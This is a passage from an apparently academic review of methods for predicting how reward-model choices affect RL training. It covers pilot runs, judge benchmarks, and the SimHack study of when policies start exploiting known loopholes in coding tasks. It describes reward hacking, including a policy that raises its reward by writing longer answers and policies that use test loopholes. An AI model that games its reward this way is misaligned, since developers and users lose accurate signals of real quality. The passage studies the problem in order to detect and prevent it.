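The forecast ranking of the reward models matched the observed ranking almost perfectly early in training but was roughly the reverse of it later. The observed ranking itself nearly reversed between steps 25 and 200, so a 30-step pilot run would have misled a developer in the same way.

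Three ordinary upgrades, which switched to reward models with more training data or a different base model, did not show this reversal. The forecast ranked them correctly early in training, and their order was the same at step 200, though a random ordering of three items is correct one time in six. Wang and colleagues think the reversal is related to cutting the reward for something the policy already does a lot. After the reward for headers fell, the policy moved much further from its starting point than forecast. None of the three upgrades made such a cut. This analysis was exploratory, and in a later test the policy again moved further after a cut, but its gold reward did not fall with the distance.

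The method also predicts the gap better than it predicts quality. The researchers tested it on 13 reward changes from earlier work whose outcomes they already knew. Its rank correlation was 0.91 to 0.99 with the change in the gap and 0.28 to 0.51 with the change in gold reward. The gold reward was the average of two Skywork reward models, so any errors they share with the proxy would go unnoticed.

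Other 2026 proposals, such as *Personalized RewardBench*, aimed to predict policy quality. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested its benchmark on two uses of judges, ranking agents that operate phones and supplying rewards for training them. Across 30 judge variants, F1, which balances precision and recall, correlated at 0.90 with how faithfully a judge ranked the agents, while precision did not predict this. Precision may matter more when the judge supplies rewards, because in verifier experiments, accepting wrong answers often harmed training more than rejecting correct ones.

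### Pilot runs

A pilot run tests the actual combination of policy, reward model and training method, which no fixed benchmark does. Developers already use such runs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, compared reward models of different sizes by training a 7-billion-parameter policy against each. RewardBench scores tracked reward model quality overall, but a higher score did not always lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test with open-ended prompts. The policy trained with the 7B reward model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while response length stayed much more stable with the 72B reward model. Developers can see this kind of pattern in the training curves without gold labels.

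The main danger in a pilot run is stopping too early. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using judges that chose between two fresh responses at each step. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes for stories, supplied the gold measure. One comparison used a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge before and after it was trained to agree with the gold judge, which raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with the more accurate judge peaked at a gold Elo rating of 803, higher than the other policy ever reached. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, while the other policy stood at 542, a lead equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons. A pilot that ended at the peak would have favoured the more accurate judge, before this small reversal appeared.

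A pilot's result can also depend on the choice of gold measure. At every size tested, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge on stored stories more often than judges that answered directly did. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered directly produced the policies with the higher peak gold rating. The gold judge also answered directly and had the same kind of training as those judges, so it may have shared some of their errors. When Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with a different judge, the result was inconclusive.

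Chance variation between runs also makes the onset of reward hacking harder to predict. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured this variation in 325 training runs on coding problems with two known loopholes, defining onset as the first step at which at least half of the policy's responses used a loophole. Predictions from five complete runs missed the median onset in five more runs of the same recipe by an average of 23.5%. A single pilot run, even at full length, may therefore be a poor guide to when hacking will begin.

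Deng and colleagues built a simulator as an alternative that needs less compute. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities that the policy answers correctly, uses a loophole or does something else. At each step, it draws responses from these probabilities and then updates them using rules fitted to earlier runs. The simulator was fitted only to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, and it predicted the median onset of hacking for eight new recipes with a 4-billion-parameter policy with an error of 11.3%. The rank correlation across recipes was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. The policy's initial rate of hacking was not enough to predict the onset, since some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the threshold.

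The simulator compares training recipes that differ in choices such as problem order or learning rate, under a reward whose loopholes the researchers know and can detect automatically. To use it with a learned reward model, a developer would first need a way to recognize exploits that may not appear until the policy finds them.
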